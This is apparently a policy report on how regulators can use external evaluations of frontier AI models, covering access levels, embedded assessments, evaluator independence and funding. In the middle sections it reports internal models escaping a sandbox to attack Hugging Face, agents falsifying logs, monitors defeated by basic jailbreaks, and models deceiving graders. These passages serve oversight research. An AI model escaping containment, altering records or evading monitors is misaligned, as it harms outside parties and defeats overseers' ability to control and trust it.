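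The usual reply is that evaluations can be useful without proving that a model is safe. A single convincing case of a model completing a dangerous task can justify stronger safeguards, even if a hundred failed attempts could not have justified removing them.

This reply is right about positive results, but it does not fully answer the objection. If a release goes ahead whenever no test has triggered a precaution, the regulator is in practice treating the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart would therefore let evaluations count in favour of safety only when developers have published their assumptions and outside experts have accepted the justifications. They say evaluators should probably still run the tests in other cases, because the results can be informative. Barrett and colleagues also want evidence about the developer's working practices, since aviation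 and nuclear regulators never rely on tests of the product alone.

### What to do with an inconclusive result

Many results will be inconclusive, like those of the 2025 wet-lab trial. A regulator's response to an inconclusive result should depend on which of these approaches it has adopted.

Under a strict if-then commitment, a regulator who gets an inconclusive result should ask for better elicitation and another test, but has no grounds for stopping the release in the meantime. If the commitment includes a safety margin, the regulator should require the safeguards as soon as testing fails to rule out the capability, and relax them if later evidence is reassuring. Anthropic took a similar approach when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 without clear proof that the model needed them.

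A regulator using risk thresholds should ask for a range instead of a single estimate of the risk. If the range includes the threshold, the decision should depend on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose a safeguard costs €10 million and would prevent an attack that would cost €5 billion. The safeguard is worth having if the chance of that attack is above 0.2%, and an inconclusive test will rarely show that the chance is lower. The same calculation can show that a long delay is not worthwhile if it costs billions and prevents very little.

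Where the law requires a safety case, the developer has not yet made its case, so the regulator should withhold approval or limit the release to settings the evidence covers. The developer could do more testing or base its argument on control measures instead. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart would stop development until the developer could justify its assumptions. This would provide the most protection, but they say many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so the halt might be indefinite.

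A regulator that accepts the Ada Lovelace Institute's view would treat an inconclusive result as a reason to investigate further and to monitor the model closely if it is released. That is reasonable for a model that the developer hosts, but if people can download the model, the developer should bear the burden of proof before release.

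## How much access do evaluators need?

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a finished model often can't tell why it failed a dangerous task. More access can help explain the failure, but it takes up the developer's staff time and exposes the developer's secrets. How much access evaluators need therefore depends on what the regulator wants to find out.

### Three levels of access to a model

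The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap. Each level combines a degree of access to the model with an amount of information about it, such as its training data, the developer's own test results and the details of its safeguards.

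The first level is *black-box access* with minimal information. Evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, but cannot inspect its internals. This is enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability or that a jailbreak works. A developer can broaden this access by supplying a version without trained refusals and switching off the filters. However, failing to find a dangerous ability can be falsely reassuring, because evaluators who cannot train the model further cannot check whether a little training would bring out an ability that prompting did not.

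The second level is *grey-box access* with substantial information, which lets evaluators see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next piece of text. These can reveal answers that sampling would probably miss. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 2% of the time, an evaluator who asks 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it (0.98²⁰), but one who can read the probabilities will see the 2% directly. The extra information also helps evaluators choose targets, such as attacks the developer didn't test. A low probability can still be falsely reassuring, because training may have suppressed the answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

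The third level is *white-box access* with comprehensive information. Evaluators can read the model's activations, compute gradients (which show how small changes to the model or its input would alter its output) and train the model further. They can try to restore a suppressed ability or look for internal signs that the model has recognised a test. Charnock and colleagues think this level probably allows the most accurate risk assessments. But even complete access to one copy of a model doesn't show whether thieves could steal the model or what the developer's staff allow it to do.

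The taxonomy matches the level of access to how much the model has changed. Black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a significant jump in capability, and white-box access a step change or a release decision that depends on the evaluation's result. This is sensible but slightly circular, because a regulator needs to know roughly how capable a model is before choosing the access needed to find out. The developer's own tests can provide a first estimate, so the regulator would need to see them early.

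Real arrangements don't fit neatly into the levels. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access through a programming interface to the final model, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought. That is black-box access, but OpenAI also provided more than minimal information by answering questions about its internal practices and supplying a guide to setting up its harness.

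Evaluators also need enough time, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some external reviews last more than 20 working days. An evaluator with white-box access and four days may learn less than one with black-box access and a month, because designing a new test and fixing its faults take time.

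Evaluators also need access to the right version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier problem and confirmed the fix in its own testing campaigns. It may well have been right, but a regulator could not have confirmed this with any amount of access to the earlier configuration.

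### Risks that arise before release

Before releasing their models, developers use them internally to write code, run experiments and help train other models. Internal agents may have fewer guardrails than the public product, and some can access the developer's training systems or model weights. An evaluation shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm from this internal use.

The clearest example is the *Hugging Face incident* of July 2026, which began when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of internal models in a sandbox. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes how the models escaped through a vulnerable piece of supporting software and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators later concluded that one of the models'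 main motivations was an interest in how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests involved. High overall coverage is not very reassuring if the unmonitored traffic includes the most dangerous work.

A release test would have missed much of this. Outside evaluators usually test a model through a programming interface, so they would not have examined OpenAI's sandbox or noticed the gap in its monitoring. They might have found that the models would attack outsiders, as the UK institute found with GPT-6 Astra, but by then the models would already have had the chance to do so.

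The finished model may also show no sign of a problem that was visible during training. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess scheming. It wants outsiders to conduct *training-run assessments*, in which they examine intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a developer notices halfway through training that a model is deceiving its graders, and penalises the deception until tests no longer detect any. The model may have stopped deceiving or become better at hiding it, but an evaluator who sees only the final version would not know that there had been any deception to investigate.

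Some evidence suggests that ordinary tests can miss serious problems of this kind. Charnock and colleagues cite "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking Anthropic model. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, yet the model showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

### The first embedded assessments

In an *embedded assessment*, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The first embedded assessments were small. In March 2026, for example, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors missed some kinds of agent activity entirely, and basic jailbreaks reliably bypassed them. METR called one flaw "highly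 non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider with access only through a programming interface would have had little chance of finding that flaw, which is good evidence for embedding evaluators.

The exercise contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed companies instead of individual releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could decide which non-public facts METR disclosed, but METR did not need their approval for the report as a whole. METR has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

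The second embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face incident. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, reviewing about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on a message board. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and that techniques for falsifying the record of an agent's commands affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Evaluators should therefore check whether agents can alter a developer's logs before relying on them.

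The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost about $400,000. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the warning comes from the investigators' own report. The warning suggests that even with deep access, a short visit cannot support strong conclusions about such a large incident.

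### What the developers promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an external team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access as well. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that, according to NPR, included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This pledge is weaker because a company could keep it while giving an auditor very little to examine.

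On 18 September, before the companies signed the accord, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded to the chief executives' promises with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent of the companies, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.
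- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to narrow, time-limited redactions.
- They should have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Their access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

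Evaluators need both access and independence. Evaluators with excellent access might still soften their report if an angry developer could end their funding, and fully independent evaluators would achieve little if they saw only what the developer chose to show them.

Charnock and colleagues divide the practical choices into seven questions and recommend an answer to each. The table compares their recommendations with the pilot terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is due to start work at OpenAI in early December 2026.

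| Question | Recommendation | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on those agents, and model alignment | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees doing similar work | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
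| How long should they stay? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When should they assess? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Once, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| What terms should apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection, all agreed in advance | No payment; OpenAI approves each embedded staff member |
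| What should they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | One report; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Who should hear about serious concerns? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board | OpenAI's executives and its independent Safety and Security Committee |

Continuous assessment is the most demanding recommendation. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers change their models, monitors and agents' permissions so often that findings soon become outdated. American nuclear regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, Charnock and colleagues suggest regular reviews, with further visits after important events. They are right to want a fixed schedule, because a developer that chooses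 when to invite evaluators can wait until it expects favourable findings. The main risk of a permanent presence is that evaluators grow too close to the people they assess. Colleagues who are not stationed at the developer could reduce this risk by reviewing the evaluators' findings.

### OpenAI's pilots

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to independent scrutiny.

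Apollo's assessment has the most useful design for a regulator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to align or control them. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentator's post that quotes the terms at length, lists the four claims they will test:

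1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Starting from claims makes it easier to see what access evaluators need. To check the third claim, for example, they need reliable records of internal use. If 10% of the records were missing, as in the Hugging Face investigation, Apollo could report finding no attempts in the rest but could not confirm the claim. Evaluators who received a collection of documents without specific claims to check might not notice what was missing. But somebody has to choose the claims, and a serious problem might fall outside all four.

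Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise between protecting confidential remarks and preventing OpenAI from vetoing findings, though readers may still not learn what the staff said.

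The pilots do not give assessors the employee-like access that Altman promised, and Transluce says so explicitly about its own terms. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

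Formal permission to interview staff also does little good if they are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said, either to CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) or publicly, that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious. Clear written rules about what staff may tell assessors would help both sides.

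The pilots are still worth having because they should give outsiders access to training records and unreleased models that release tests rarely cover. But thezvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A regulator should treat them as studies of particular questions, not as assurance about the company.

The EU's AI Office may help to settle what such assessments should involve. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. The office asks what access and duration would be appropriate, who might grade evaluators, how to resolve disputes over scope, and on what grounds a developer might redact or delay a report. OpenAI's pilots fall short of the recommendations on most of these points. With common answers, each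 evaluator would not have to negotiate these terms alone with a much larger company.

### How much assurance an assessment gives

Besides knowing what evaluators can see, a regulator needs to know how far to trust their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* for this purpose. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Each higher level requires stronger evidence, up to AAL-4, which is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

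At a low level of assurance, an auditor might accept the logs of agents' activity that a company exports and check whether they support its claims. At the highest level, the auditor would also need independent evidence that the logs were complete and unedited. Short pilots in which the developer selects much of the material provide assurance near the lower end of this scale. That level may be enough to find faults in a cooperative company's safeguards, but not to enforce a rule against a company with a strong reason to cheat.

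### What access costs

The most serious risk of deeper access is that somebody steals the model or learns how to defeat its safeguards. Even with grey-box access, an evaluator may be able to use the model's output probabilities to infer its size and parts of its design. Versions that do not refuse harmful requests would be useful to criminals, and a developer cannot recall stolen weights.

Technical measures can reduce these risks. Developers can let evaluators analyse a model's internals through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments, also allow this but currently require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss such protections for remote evaluations that go beyond black-box access. Working on site can be safer still, because evaluators use the company's computers and their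 credentials do not travel over the internet. Deep access in the developer's offices may therefore carry less risk of theft than shallower remote access.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need confidentiality, to protect their unpublished test questions. This makes on-site work less attractive for some tests, because a developer could record questions run on its own machines and later train a model on them. An evaluator might sensibly examine training records on site but run its secret tests remotely.

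Evaluators can also remember trade secrets and take them to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor. Certain senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to pass on secrets than an employee who can move straight to a rival. However, the restrictions would also make it harder to recruit from an already small group of experts.

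The developer has to provide equipment, supervise visitors and answer their questions, much as it would for new employees. The burden on evaluators is probably greater, because few organisations can do this work and anyone embedded at one company cannot test another's models. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessments particularly valuable when models approach or reach dangerous capability thresholds, and it stresses that they complement internal processes without replacing them. Because evaluators are scarce, they should probably start with the most capable developers. Developers can also lose a lot by doing without them. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

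Publication is harder to resolve because a detailed report can expose weaknesses that attackers could use, and it may also embarrass the developer or create legal trouble. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. While assessments remain voluntary, only companies that agree to be assessed face these risks. Some developers may therefore want the right to approve the text or to withdraw before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams, for instance, had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

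A developer's right to block publication can make published reports misleading even if every sentence in them is true. If half of all assessments found a serious problem and developers blocked 80% of those reports, about 83% of the published reports would be favourable (0.5/0.6), and readers could not tell how many were missing. A regulator should at least require developers to disclose every assessment when it begins, so that missing reports can be noticed. Giving the regulator the full findings in confidence would be better still, since it needs them more than the public does.

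### Testing without an invitation

Some researchers test models without the developer's agreement. They can choose questions that the developer would rather not ask, but it may suspend their accounts or threaten legal action, especially if the work involves bypassing safeguards.

Software security has dealt with a similar problem through legal protections and rewards for people who report flaws. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop organised by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence wanted comparable "safe harbours" for people who test AI. Longpre and others proposed two kinds in 2024, as Charnock and colleagues note. A *legal safe harbour* would protect good-faith researchers from legal reprisals, and a *technical safe harbour* would protect them from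 losing their accounts. Researchers need both because either a lawsuit or a suspended account can end a project.

An attacker could claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue researchers, would need conditions. These could include reporting serious flaws to the developer first, keeping working attacks confidential for a time and never targeting real people or systems. The developer could still act against anyone who broke these conditions. Researchers should be able to register in advance, because the developer might sometimes struggle to tell them from attackers while a test was under way.

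Uninvited testers have only an ordinary customer's access, so they cannot replace embedded evaluators. But the developer does not set the scope of their work or approve their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter therefore calls for broader access for independent researchers alongside embedded evaluation.

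## Who is competent and independent enough to evaluate?

An evaluator with all the access they ask for can still write a misleading report. They may not know how to test the risk, or they may hesitate to publish what they found. A security firm might be excellent at finding flaws but depend on the developer for a third of its income. A university group with no ties to industry might wrongly conclude that a model is harmless because it never gave the model the right tools.

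A regulator can check competence partly by watching evaluators work. For example, it could train a model to do something dangerous when prompted in a certain way, and see which evaluators find the behaviour. Independence is harder to check this way, because an evaluator that wants to please developers has no reason to hide what it finds in the regulator's exercise. Rules on independence therefore mostly concern an evaluator's money, jobs and ownership, which are only a rough guide to whether its findings are honest.

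### Skills and supply

Evaluators need to know both how to test models and how the harm in question could occur. A virologist who doesn't know how to test models may take a model's first refusal as proof that it can't provide dangerous information, while a machine-learning engineer who doesn't know virology may not notice that a model's long answer is wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that people with both kinds of expertise remain scarce. It also recommends that evaluators show they can protect confidential information before they receive it.

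The Forum describes three roles for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supplement the developer's staff, for example by designing a biology test that the company lacks the expertise to write. A statement that "outside experts tested the model" could describe any of the three. A regulator should not count the third as independent evidence, because someone doing that work is close to being a contractor on the developer's team.

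"Third-party" is ambiguous too. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reserves the term for researchers who have no contract with the developer and calls contracted research "second-party". The Frontier Model Forum uses "third-party" for both.

The head of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide did this work. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that all the specialised ones were in the United States and the United Kingdom. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and helped review DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A regulator that insists on evaluators with no past ties to developers may therefore have to accept less skilled ones.

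### The AI Office's proposed scores

The EU's AI Office wants to score external evaluators on qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. Experts attended from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected for their experience of evaluating models or their work on AI governance.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, dated 21 October, gives the main criteria. Evaluators should have expertise in the relevant field and the skills to assess systemic risks, and should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Workshop participants gave positive feedback overall, but they raised questions and concerns and suggested clarifying how the scoring would work and how to judge financial and management independence. The AI Office responded at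 the workshop and in a written report, and says its views may change as the field develops. The criteria are therefore a strong indication of what the office will expect, but they are not settled requirements.

The proposal concerns evaluators whom developers engage under the Code of Practice. In its June call for participants, the European Commission excluded the requirements for the AI Act's scientific panel and for Commission-appointed experts, who come under separate rules. A good score would not by itself qualify anyone to evaluate a model for the Commission.

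If the office averaged the scores for skill and independence, an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for skill and 2 for independence would get the same result as one with 6 and 5. The first could do more damage, because a biased report by a highly skilled evaluator is hard to fault. Setting a minimum for each score would prevent this, although in a field with very few specialists the office might need to make exceptions and require full disclosure.

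### AEF-1

Evaluators have also written a standard for themselves. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum, which now has twelve members, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the conditions cover access to the model, pay that depends on the findings, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest.

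In practice, AEF-1 works mainly through disclosure. According to NPR, SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release, but that it got four. AEF-1 says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the time it had. The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure lets readers know to give little weight to the absence of a finding.

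METR's disclosures are unusually frank. It says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, except that the companies give it access to their products and some free computing power. It acknowledges that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also reports that it shares a research centre with some of their staff and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

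### The criticism of AEF-1

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that disclosures like these do not go nearly far enough and that the Forum's members are too entangled with the industry to count as independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Under METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies this test and expects that most people would, just as they would distrust an environmental inspector with similar ties to BP and Shell.

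Some people involved in the Forum's work responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He then published a second post on 3 December about what he sees as its loopholes. As of early December 2026, the Forum does not appear to have replied publicly.

The clearest argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) concerns employment. The checklist covers evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". In a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source appears to be METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide the conflict, but a less candid evaluator could have hidden it without breaking this rule. The journal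 PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

He also points out that AEF-1 bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could still assess OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The case still shows why evaluators should disclose ties to a developer's competitors, which might gain from a harsh report.

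Bak-Coleman also objects that under AEF-1 an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being given access again.

The Forum could easily close the gap on employment by asking about jobs held in the past four years and current job talks. A complete ban on recent employees would exclude experts needed in such a small field. Bak-Coleman describes a useful compromise from American heart associations, which let an expert with a relevant tie help discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected by that tie. In the same way, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how OpenAI's systems work while other people grade the results and write the conclusions.

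The effect of donors' interests is harder to judge. A donor with shares in AI companies might prefer reassuring reports, but one who gives because they fear a catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns of both industry capture and ideological capture. Even if donors disclosed their interests, readers would not know which way to correct for them. The connections Bak-Coleman maps do not show that anyone changed a finding. He says his argument is about the structure and whether the public can trust it, and he seems right on that narrower point.

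The most serious objection to evaluators' independence is that they hope for future access, because this applies even to those who take no money. No checklist can remove that hope while developers decide who gets access.

### Direct contracts and donations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. A small set of outside evaluators appears repeatedly in the rest, and in some cases the developer helps fund the evaluator. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide a disproportionate share of these evaluators' funding.

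When developers pay evaluators directly, findings can become biased even if every evaluator is honest and no developer asks for a favourable report. Suppose half of evaluators are strict and criticise 60% of models, while the other half are lenient and criticise 20%. A developer keeps its evaluator after a favourable report. After a critical one, it switches half the time, choosing a replacement at random. Over many releases, the lenient evaluators would end up with three-quarters of the work, and the share of critical reports would fall from 40% to 30%.

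The problem is worse when evaluators have other business with the company they assess. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps another part of Anthropic promote its products to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Days later, the AI Evaluator Forum said in its letter on embedding that evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's arrangement seems to fall short of this standard if Accenture's other work for it is significant.

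Donations avoid the direct conflict, but they can leave an evaluator dependent on one source. For example, Epoch AI, a research non-profit that produces benchmarks, received $8.5 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in April 2025, and its *Funders* page lists a further grant of $22.7 million from the same funder in October 2026. A change in a single donor's priorities could badly harm an organisation funded this way.

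Donations also leave developers in control of access and time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### Levies and public money

Developers could instead pay into a common fund. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimates that this would be about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies at mid-2025 spending levels. Even $10 million would pay for five trials like the 2025 wet-lab trial. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would select and pay the evaluators. If it assigned them at random, the share of critical reports in the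 example above would return to 40%.

The proposal has two weaknesses. A developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending, so the levy would have to count rent too. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding. That might be the quickest way to start, but companies that join voluntarily could leave if they disliked the reports, so a compulsory levy would be more secure.

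*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats evaluation as a public good, like the measurement standards that NIST maintains, and argues for publicly funded institutes that the law protects from developers' interests. The institutes would also need to pay expert evaluators well.

A public institute doesn't depend on a developer's fees, but it may still depend on the developer's cooperation, as the UK institute did with GPT-5.5's safeguards. Governments also have their own interests. An agency that must promote its country's industry, as CAISI must to some extent, could find it awkward to publish a damning report on a national champion.

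Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. A regulator could choose the evaluator and charge the developer. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, allows a regulator to commission an examination of another organisation. BABL AI sells AI audits, so it has an interest in the use of such standards, but separating these roles is useful whoever does the audit. The regulator would still need legal powers or the developer's agreement to give evaluators access.

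### Auditors and boiler inspectors

Financial auditing is the usual example of the risks of direct contracts between evaluators and the companies they assess. Companies pay their own auditors, and Koivula and Tlaie cite research finding that such incentives bias audits towards conclusions that managers like. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Accenture's position is fairly similar, since it would also be assessing a client while doing other business with it, but this does not show that Accenture will behave as Andersen did.

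In other respects auditors have an easier job. They compare accounts with established rules, and a company can seldom avoid an audit by refusing them access. Evaluators of foundation models have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is dangerous, and they can usually work only if the developer agrees. Having developers pay evaluators as companies pay auditors, but without these legal supports, would copy the weakest part of the audit system.

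Koivula and Tlaie also borrow the idea of rotation, which UK rules require for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation would limit how close an evaluator could get to one developer. But new evaluators need time to learn a company's systems, and with a few dozen organisations in the field, a developer could quickly run out of qualified evaluators. Changing the lead evaluator while keeping some of the team would be a less demanding compromise.

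Germany's technical inspection bodies, known as TÜV, are a more hopeful precedent. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Industry-funded inspection can evidently be useful, at least when many companies share an inspector and none controls it.

But boiler owners had good reason to want an honest inspector, because an explosion could destroy their own property. Much of the harm from a foundation model would fall on people outside the company, so developers have less to lose from a lenient inspection. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability laws that make developers responsible for harm, along with lower insurance premiums for developers that undergo credible evaluations. They admit that global, systemic risks are hard to insure.

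Inspectors also knew what a faulty boiler looked like, and a boiler changes little between inspections. Models, their safeguards and the software around them can change within weeks. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, for audits that repeat on a schedule or after events such as a model update. Software compares logs and test results with set limits and reports whether the system still conforms. This suits requirements that already have a measurement, such as the share of known jailbreaks that a filter blocks, but is much less suited to finding dangers that nobody has thought to measure. It also depends on logs that agents cannot alter.

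### When outside findings should prevail

Developers generally see outside evaluation as an addition to their own work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders bring fresh methods and specialised knowledge, while internal teams remain responsible for assessing the models. Developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. OpenAI took this approach in the version of its safety framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated. OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The paper gave the framework 25% for having outsiders replicate OpenAI's evaluations.

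There are good reasons to keep internal testing central. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, observes that self-assessments benefit from better access to relevant material and will often be the starting point for independent ones. Outsiders also make mistakes, and one who has had four days with a model may misread a result that the developer's staff could explain in an hour. Letting any evaluator stop any release would give a lot of power to unelected organisations that may have interests of their own.

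If outside evaluation only supplements the developer's own, a developer can commission one, receive a critical report and release the model anyway. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The developer pays for a delay, while the public bears much of the risk of release, so the developer's judgement is least reliable when its interests conflict with the public's.

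A reasonable rule would let outside evaluators' findings override the developer's more favourable tests if the evaluators can demonstrate a danger, for example by repeatedly getting usable weapons advice from the product that customers will use. The override would last until the developer fixed the problem or showed that the demonstration was flawed. An outsider's failure to find a danger should never override a warning from the developer's own staff, who may have looked harder. If the two sides disagree on a matter of judgement, such as how many criminals would use one of the model's abilities, a regulator should decide, because neither the developer nor the evaluator is accountable to the people at risk.

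## How do governments use evaluations?

The usefulness of an evaluation to a government depends largely on what the government can do with the result. If the UK AI Security Institute finds a dangerous capability, it can warn the developer and publish its findings. The European Commission can also fine the developer, keep the model off the EU market, or order the developer to reduce the risk. The EU has the most detailed rules on evaluation, and it began enforcing them in August 2026.

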